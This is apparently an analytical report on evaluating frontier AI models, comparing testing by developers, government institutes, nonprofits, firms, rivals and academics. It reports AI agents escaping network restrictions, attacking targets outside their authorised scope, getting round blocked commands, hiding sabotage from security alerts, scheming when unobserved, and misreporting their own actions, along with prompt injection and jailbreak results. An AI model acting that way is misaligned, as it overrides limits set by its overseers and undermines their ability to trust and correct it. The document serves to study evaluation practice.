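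The number of attempts alone can't explain the difference between OpenAI's internal result and Gray Swan's. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 is at most 15 × 0.21%, or about 3.2%. So, if an attempt means roughly the same thing in both tests, Gray Swan's attacks worked more often. This may be because Gray Swan selected strong attacks, because Astra had been trained against GPT-Red, which supplied the internal test, or both. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the less flattering number as well, but it mentions a held-out attacker only for its jailbreak tests, not for this one.

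Anthropic's executive summary for Opus 5.5 describes robustness mostly in words. The model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports, and its cyber safeguards are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the summary doesn't include how long it searched. Anthropic is more candid about what got worse. As an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, although it also helped most often with benign and dual-use security work.

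Results in different companies' cards are hard to compare, even when they use the same benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, about a quarter of Astra's 8.5%. But the two companies report different rates for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure is 20.0% and OpenAI's is 27.0%. They may have used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model, since OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. Comparing each model with its own company's figure for Sol is probably fairer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was just under a third, which still favours Opus 5 if these ratios would hold on a common test.

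The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were independent and representative of real attacks.

UK AISI tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's card describes this test but gives no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a more important omission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks. UK AISI may not have had the comparison ready by launch day,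 but the finding runs counter to OpenAI's main claim, based on its own tests, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for readers who won't open the full card, also makes the claim. It omits UK AISI's finding and gives no attack success rates. The overview does acknowledge that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

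### The case for testing in-house

Outside testers would struggle to replace much of this work. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its written reasoning on two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with an older model's. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but it thought the short testing period and Astra's frequent suspicion of being tested made this weak evidence of the model's alignment. OpenAI could read both models' reasoning and test them on its own employees' work.

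Developers also know what a model was trained on, so they can tell whether it has already seen a test. OpenAI built one evaluation after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on it. In this test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the evaluator checks whether the agent tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Knowledge of the training data can also expose mistakes in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an earlier statement that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. The company had also trained on the public test set, though the reported scores came from a separate set. An outsider would have struggled to discover this from the model's answers.

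Internal teams can respond to incidents quickly. OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face incident by the time Astra launched, about six weeks after the company disclosed the incident. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted services in one unusual kind of task, so Astra's result is only limited evidence about other situations.

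The best argument for internal testing is that the developer can fix what it finds. An outsider who breaks a safeguard can report it, but only the developer can retrain the model or change its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier. The developer can also search records that nobody else holds. Anthropic searched transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, though it began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

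### Choosing the test, the threshold and the result

Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of self-assessment, given how it has gone in other industries. The results can mislead even when developers don't cheat.

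The choice of test prompts can make a new model look more robust than an old one even when it isn't. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do badly on it. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a tenth of all possible prompts, but on unrelated ones. If the test contains only prompts that beat the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally robust. In a separate post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, some of the gap comes from that choice.

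Developers also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection evaluations from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to perfect to be told apart. This is a good reason, but dropping tests makes progress harder to follow from one card to the next.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic reports updating two of them since its previous Risk Report, one for the automation of AI research and the other for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is inevitable in a young science, but a threshold restrains a company much less if the company can revise it whenever a model gets close to it.

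Even a fixed threshold is hard to apply once models saturate the tests behind it. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are "fully saturated" and that the company is "going on vibes". In February, he had argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its decision process was breaking down. Its judgement doesn't always favour the company. In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

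The developer also decides what to publish. In answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it has the final say over what goes in its system cards, including excerpts from outside testers' reports, and that it shows testers its planned summaries before release. xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered yes to the same question but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it declined to name, so a "yes" in such a survey can refer to planned testing.

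Less commercially important topics get even less attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared developers' release reports with outside evaluations of matters such as bias and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined in some areas, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers indicated that they often give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help sell a product or a regulation requires them. That explanation seems plausible for robustness too. A bank may well ask about prompt injection before it buys an agent, but few customers are likely to ask how the grader's errors differed between two models.

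### Can internal remedies work?

One remedy is to have another team in the company check the testers' work. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), proposes a team that examines whether risk management works and reports to the board of directors rather than to senior management. The separate reporting line matters because an executive responsible for a launch date has a reason to prefer favorable results. Such a team could compare a draft system card with the underlying records. It might have caught the misconfigured health evaluation behind some of Astra's published scores, which OpenAI corrected 19 days after launch. Schuett concedes that management can capture an internal audit team, and there is little public evidence of how well one works at an AI company. Anthropic's Risk Report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's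 own model, which may catch errors but provides nothing like the independence of a separate reporting line.

Thresholds set in advance have some effect on what developers do. After OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level, it paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter safeguards until the work complied. A company could make its thresholds more binding by publishing the tests behind each one before training begins and explaining every later change. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was made for scientific reasons or for the company's convenience.

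The power to block a release or stop a training run is useful only if someone uses it in time. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. The alarm can also fail. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage simulated company systems and hide the sabotage, the model sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

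Staff may know about problems that never appear in a system card. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises a November report by Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. A protected channel to the board, or to Schuett's internal auditors, would let staff report such concerns without going to a journalist. It would do little good if the person who received the report couldn't delay a release. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to interview staff and examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as test its models.

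### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests have stopped at least one launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on beyond what the user had authorised without asking first, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

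The model had improved in other ways. Mint reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence makes an agent more valuable to customers, yet OpenAI stopped the release because of the tests, one day before its annual developer conference. This is good evidence that internal evaluations can stop a planned launch.

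The cancellation is weaker evidence that developers do so reliably. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It also followed months of public incidents and came just after OpenAI's chief executive had backed calls for a slower pace, so the company had more reason than usual to be cautious. Jain's comments also leave unclear whether the safety team could have blocked the release over the objections of other executives.

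It is also unclear what standard the model had to meet. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which suggests that OpenAI was partly checking whether the new model was worse than the old one. A rule based on that comparison catches deterioration but not faults the old model already had, and UK AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra go well outside its authorised scope. Companies also don't always apply the rule. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 despite its low refusal rate for malicious requests, relying on additional safeguards in production.

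According to Exame, OpenAI later described its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after that decision. The original press report did not name the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had done worse on, so its readers could not look up the new model's results on them.

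## Governments, nonprofits, firms and rival developers as evaluators

Developers invite government institutes, nonprofits, commercial firms and occasionally a competitor to test their models. Most of this testing is contracted, but it can still reveal facts that a system card omits, such as UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessor. These four kinds of evaluator differ in what they know, whom they answer to and what they could lose by reporting bad results.

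### Government institutes

Government institutes can use classified information and call on state experts in weapons and cyber attacks. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers for income. But their legal powers are limited. The British and American institutes have mostly tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the UK seemed to be leaning away from making such tests compulsory.

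UK AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse show what a well-staffed institute can do. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak and record how long they need. Its 2025 trends report describes a fortyfold increase in this time between two models released six months apart, from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The experts broke both models, so an attack success rate would not have shown this progress.

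The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse. If each figure comes from a single search, a lucky guess on the first model could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it. But the experts had six more months of practice by the second search, so the true improvement may be more than fortyfold. Even so, a determined attacker with the same skills could spend seven hours on a search.

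In September 2025, CAISI, the American institute, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which tested robustness. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In prompt injection tests, agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models.

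The higher of the two jailbreak figures is stronger evidence than the lower one. A model that can be jailbroken 94% of the time with a well-known technique is clearly weak, whereas a low rate against a known technique is only modest evidence of strength. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) on its own servers, so it tested the model without any filters that a company hosting it might add.

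The main weakness of government institutes is that they answer to ministers, who have their own reasons to like or dislike a result.

### Nonprofits

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known nongovernmental evaluators of this kind, and few developers could easily replace their specialities. METR specializes in measuring autonomous work. Apollo, which started as a nonprofit in 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from the people in charge of it. Neither can compel a developer to act. They can only decline an engagement or, where their agreements allow it, publish their findings.

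Apollo and OpenAI worked together on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The researchers then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments that differed from the training. This tested whether the good behaviour was robust to changed conditions. For o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

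The researchers then checked whether the models behaved better because they detected that they were being tested. The trained models recognised tests more often, and when the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common as it rose and more common as it fell. So the drop to 0.4% partly reflects evaluation awareness, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher. This check is the best reason to involve a specialist, because a less suspicious evaluator might have published the first result without it.

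As evaluators, nonprofits are weak because they are small and depend on developers' goodwill. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was too little time to reach strong conclusions. Evaluators also know that a developer that dislikes their reports can invite someone else next time.

### Commercial firms

Firms can hire quickly, repeat a test for every new product and specialise. Developers, buyers or governments pay them, and they have only the powers their contracts give them. A firm working with a developer can produce results that are unflattering to that developer. For example, Astra did worse on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark than in OpenAI's own tests.

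Vals AI tests products on professional work. In February 2025 it published a comparison of legal AI tools, using questions from law firms and a baseline of answers from human lawyers. Four vendors took part, and each chose which of the seven tasks to enter. Harvey entered its assistant in six, and it came top in five and scored 94.8% on questions about documents. LexisNexis also entered a product but withdrew it.

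The study measured accuracy on ordinary work, which is what most law firms want to know first, and involved no attacks. Its weakness is that vendors could pick their tasks and leave, so the published scores come disproportionately from products whose vendors expected them to do well, and a buyer can't tell whether a missing product was worse. An evaluator that bought ordinary accounts and tested every product would avoid this problem, but it would probably lose some of the vendors' cooperation.

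Ownership can also change after a government or customer has chosen a firm. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, announced in February 2025 that it had become the US institute's first independent model evaluator. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy 49% of the company. Scale's earlier tests may have been sound, but a developer competing with Meta would have had good reason not to let Scale test its next model.

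### Rival developers

A rival developer has the skills and plenty of computing power to evaluate a model, and it doesn't need the other company's money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its own models, such as filters, because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to the models and not to the full products.

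OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the operator's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help a simulated user with harmful requests. It also judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models.

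That last finding is the most credible, since Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. OpenAI's jailbreak result needs more caution because OpenAI had these tests while developing its own models, which may have given o3 an advantage over models whose makers had never seen them. Anthropic's tests may have favoured Claude in the same way. Swapping tests helps because each company's results reveal faults that the other's own tests missed, but it doesn't produce a fair ranking.

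Rival developers may exaggerate the faults in each other's models. They may also be lenient if they expect to test each other again, which would be harder to notice. Mutual testing also lasts only as long as both companies want it. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms, although Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

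### Confirming a result or testing it another way

The developer has to decide what kind of check it wants, whoever the evaluator is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates confirmation, in which an outsider examines the developer's own tests, from what it calls robustness, in which the outsider applies its own methods. It adds a third function, supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff. Supplementation improves the developer's internal work but doesn't serve as a check on that work.

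An evaluator can confirm a developer's claims in three ways. It can rerun the developer's tests to see whether the results match. It can review the method without running anything, such as by asking whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Or it can check each step of the argument from the evidence to the decision to release.

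OpenAI's cyber jailbreak results for Astra show why the type of outside check matters. An outsider who replayed the same prompts would probably get similar numbers and could honestly confirm them. But if OpenAI had chosen prompts that beat its older models, the replay would have the same bias. A review of the method would catch the problem but couldn't measure the true difference between the models. Measuring it requires writing new attacks and using them on both Astra and the older models.

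Independent methods also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biology. When an outsider's result differs from the developer's, the model may have a real weakness or the new test may be faulty, and evaluators usually have to compare the two set-ups line by line to find out which.

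The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with independent methods added as a model gets close. This saves money, but it is circular because it relies on the developer's own tests, which most need checking, to measure how close the model is. Running a few cheap independent tests on every major model would be a reasonable precaution. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent staff inside the company to do open-ended testing, which may be useful but should not count as outside evidence.

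### Do different laboratories get the same answer?

Results from outside evaluators are worth much less if two competent laboratories would get different ones. National institutes have tested this directly, though only on a small scale. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

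| Institute | First reported score | After joint debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | no change reported |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | no change reported |

Singapore and the US had used the same worked examples in their prompts, yet their scores were furthest apart. The model got 10.1% of the problems wrong in Singapore's first run and only 3.6% in the American run. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their programs extracted the final answer from its text. After the correction, Singapore and the US nearly agreed, while the British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a little more than the sum of the two stated margins.

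On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the three institutes deliberately used different prompts to test the same model. The UK scored it at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US, which spent extra time refining its instructions, at 82.7. The exercise is good evidence that laboratories may disagree before they compare code but can agree afterwards.

Safeguard tests should be harder to reproduce than tests with one right answer, such as mathematics problems, because whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. A second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), compared AI and human graders on safety tests in several languages. The third and largest exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language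 in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request left out a detail that a careful assistant would ask about.

Two unnamed models, tested as agents, passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These poor results reflect capability as well as safety. Agents also failed innocent tasks if they couldn't operate their tools, so a more capable but equally safe agent would have scored higher. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in some failure of execution.

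UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* is more informative about graders. Two other AI models and human annotators separately judged the agents' records. The exercise found that the AI judges disagreed with the annotators about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient for most languages. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. The annotators also disagreed with each other. Some saw harm in a record where others saw none, and some forced a pass or fail where others marked the case as impossible to assess.

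The UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open models on hacking exercises, varying one setting at a time. Changing most of these settings made little difference. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. The weaker model encountered one in 40% of its failed attempts, and the stronger model in 13%. A wrong filename in one task caused four of ten attempts to fail. Published accounts of the exercise also disagree on one result. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when the researchers made its output more random and that Model F barely changed, but UK AISI's summary reverses the two models.

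A report by nine national participants can contain fewer than nine independent confirmations of its findings. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, checked who had done what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, translated and annotated, but no document shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. The other institutes made a valuable contribution by checking the grading and providing expertise, but most did not repeat the experiment.

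The US and UK institutes' first joint evaluation of an unreleased model had a similar limit. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the two ran "separate but complementary tests" on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they covered more ground than either could have alone, but where their tests differed, neither institute's results could confirm the other's.

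Official guidance won't settle the matter soon, because the national institutes have not yet agreed on a common method for most of the robustness tests that are important to a regulator. In July 2026 their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators to check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The agent exercise had shown that this check was necessary. However, the guidance does not cover safeguard testing, red teaming or agents.

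### Who should do what

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a work from Oxford, studied nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts, nuclear cyber security and medical software. It split every audit into three steps that different bodies can handle: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, the public regulator is deeply involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state mainly oversees the auditors.

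Stein and colleagues first consider how critical an audit is. Public bodies tend to be more involved when the information is sensitive, the developer's claims are expensive to verify, the risk is uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. When these concerns are minor, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access. The last step is to match each part of the audit with a suitable body. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require some access to a model's internals. Private evaluators under public oversight could run tests through the ordinary interface and audit a company's governance and security.

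This is an argument by analogy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well. They assumed that a regime works best when the auditor suits the conditions of the industry. That is plausible, but lobbying or habit may have shaped a regime instead.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, build on this work with a more detailed set of criteria. Their question is narrower, since it concerns who should create a test and not who should run it. The abstract counts nine criteria, but the section that defines them has eight headings, four about the risk and four about the method:

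- how rare the necessary knowledge of the risk is;
- whether the work needs classified information;
- how urgently anyone needs the test;
- how important it is that the test's creator has good reason to prevent the harm;
- how much access to the model the work requires;
- how much it costs;
- how rare the necessary technical skill is;
- how easily someone else could check that the finished test works.

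Thurnherr and colleagues apply these criteria in two rounds. They first identify who is capable of creating the test, then consider which of those candidates would be quickest and whether they are independent enough for the risk at stake. A capable body with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable, provided that a public body would notice if the test didn't work. The criteria have no weights, so two reasonable people could apply them and disagree, but they still help show what the disagreement is about.

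The three tasks below come out quite differently.

| Task | Designs the test | Runs it | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards with classified content | Government institute | Government institute, with deep access | Government institute, checked by an ally where secrecy rules allow |
| Prompt injection in a commercial agent | Competing firms and nonprofits, as well as the developer | The same firms, on the public product | Buyers, with a public body checking the testers |
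| Reliability in a hospital | Clinicians and evaluation specialists | The hospital, on its own systems | The medical regulator or a body it appoints |

The first case, testing whether a model gives detailed help with advanced biological weapons, is the easiest to assign. The possible harm is enormous, and evaluators may need classified facts, which a private firm can't easily hold, to tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. Thurnherr and colleagues assign almost the same example to government institutes. They also warn against overstating the need for clearance, because much biological risk testing checks whether a model can explain methods or fix failed experiments, and that information is not secret. An institute should therefore keep the classified part for itself and fund others to do the rest.

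For prompt injection tests, nearly every consideration favors competing firms over a government team. The attacks need no state secrets, testers can use the public product, and a program can check whether the agent sent money or leaked a file. Agents change often, so speed and repetition matter more than they do for a biological test. Several competing firms would also probably find more weaknesses than one government team. However, customers or developers may prefer whichever firm finds the fewest. A public body could guard against this by giving each firm some agents with known weaknesses and publishing how many each firm finds. This would also supply the detection rates that laboratories rarely publish.

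An assistant that summarises patients' notes before surgery may pass every general benchmark and still omit an allergy because the hospital records it in an unusual field. Testing for such failures requires the hospital's own software and doctors who know which omissions are dangerous. The hospital should therefore collect most of the evidence, with help from specialists who know how to measure consistency over repeated runs. But patients bear the harm and can't inspect the evidence, so by Stein and colleagues' reasoning, a public body should judge whether it is good enough.

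Language differences make the local part of an evaluation more important. Adan and colleagues emphasise that the AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on an imported AI judge could therefore miss dangerous mistakes that a Kiswahili-speaking nurse would see at once.

Rival developers don't have a row in the table because they aren't the obvious choice to lead any of these tasks. They are most useful as an extra source of attacks for the second task. Nonprofits can contribute to all three tasks, and their best role is often to work out how to test something before anyone else knows how, as Apollo did with scheming.

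### Can public institutes be trusted with the hardest tests?

This division gives governments the highest-stakes tasks, and there are good reasons to be uneasy about that. When CAISI published its DeepSeek comparison, the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI belongs to his department, which also ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. Accurate findings can still reflect an agenda, since somebody chose to test Chinese models that month and to give the results a political headline. Priorities can also change when the government does. Hersey reported doubts about the US institute's future as early as November 2024, and the US was no longer taking part by the third joint exercise, in July 2025.

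The objection also concerns staffing. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that shrinking public budgets could turn government institutes into a "single point of failure", which is partly why they want a range of evaluators with different funders.

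Political direction does less harm when others can repeat the work. DeepSeek's weights are public, so any well-equipped laboratory that doubts the 94% figure can run a similar test. A minister might reasonably decide which risks deserve attention, but the institute's scientists can fix the method in advance and publish the result whether or not it suits the minister. An institute that hands prompt injection and most routine testing to supervised firms also has more staff for the work that only it can do.

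The reply is much weaker for classified tests, where outsiders can check neither the questions nor the answers. The realistic safeguard is an allied government's institute, which could use its own cleared staff to repeat a sample of the tests and would have less reason to please the first country's ministers. Few institutes could do this today. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. They recommend this to protect independence, but it would also leave more countries able to keep testing if one government cut its institute's budget or told it to stop.

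## Academic and independent researchers who test without an invitation

A doctoral student with an ordinary paid account can start testing a new model on the day it goes on sale. The evaluation is fully independent because the developer doesn't choose the student, set the questions or edit the paper. But the student sees very little of the system. When the product refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model, a filter or the app around them, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The developer may also change the product during the experiment.

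Researchers who want more access usually have to apply to a company programme, and the company decides who gets in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Outsiders can get that kind of access only if Anthropic agrees. The most independent researchers therefore tend to have the least access.

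Open-weight models are the main exception. Anyone can download the trained network, examine its internals, retrain it and keep the same version for years, without an account that the developer could suspend. However, a download doesn't include the filters and monitoring of a hosted product, and many developers don't release the weights of their best models. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute listed public weights for the leading models of DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, but only for lesser models from Google and xAI.

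### How public benchmarks go stale

University groups and nonprofits maintain many of the benchmarks that others rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses two from Stanford and others from the Center for AI Safety. Once researchers publish a benchmark, its questions can spread into training data, and developers can tune their models to it. Someone then has to write new questions every few months, and the original grant may not cover that work.

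Robustness benchmarks go out of date especially fast. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attacks and defences keep changing, while existing benchmarks still contain old attacks on old models.

One remedy is to keep the test secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes leaderboards whose organisers hide some or all of the process, including those run by Scale AI. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the questions, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on no closed model, and kept the other attacks private. They also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This helps the developers fix their products, but they can now train against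 those attacks, so a later test that reused them would favour these developers over others.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, has no fixed list of questions. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The scores measure visitors' preferences rather than robustness, but the Arena's problems could arise on any leaderboard where developers compete.

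*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena let a few developers enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. It found no private versions from academic laboratories.

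A developer who publishes only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are identical. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several is, on average, higher than a single score. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

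Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer that can discard the lower score gains those places without improving its model. With errors of this size, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. The gain is probably larger for real versions, which differ from each other. Two versions of a bigger model, for example, scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

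Private entries also let developers collect the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data greatly improved performance on Arena-style questions but didn't improve general knowledge.

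Live questions don't fully prevent contamination either. Of the prompts visitors typed in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained to the organisers that one of its models appeared too rarely. This is a reason to be careful with their estimates of who received how much data, but it matters less for their point about picking the best score, which follows from simple statistics.

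Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including private ones, and to cap private entries at, for example, three versions at a time. The same rules would make sense for robustness tests. A developer that privately runs ten versions of a safeguard through an outside benchmark and then publishes the lowest attack success rate benefits from luck in the same way.

### Reporting a flaw

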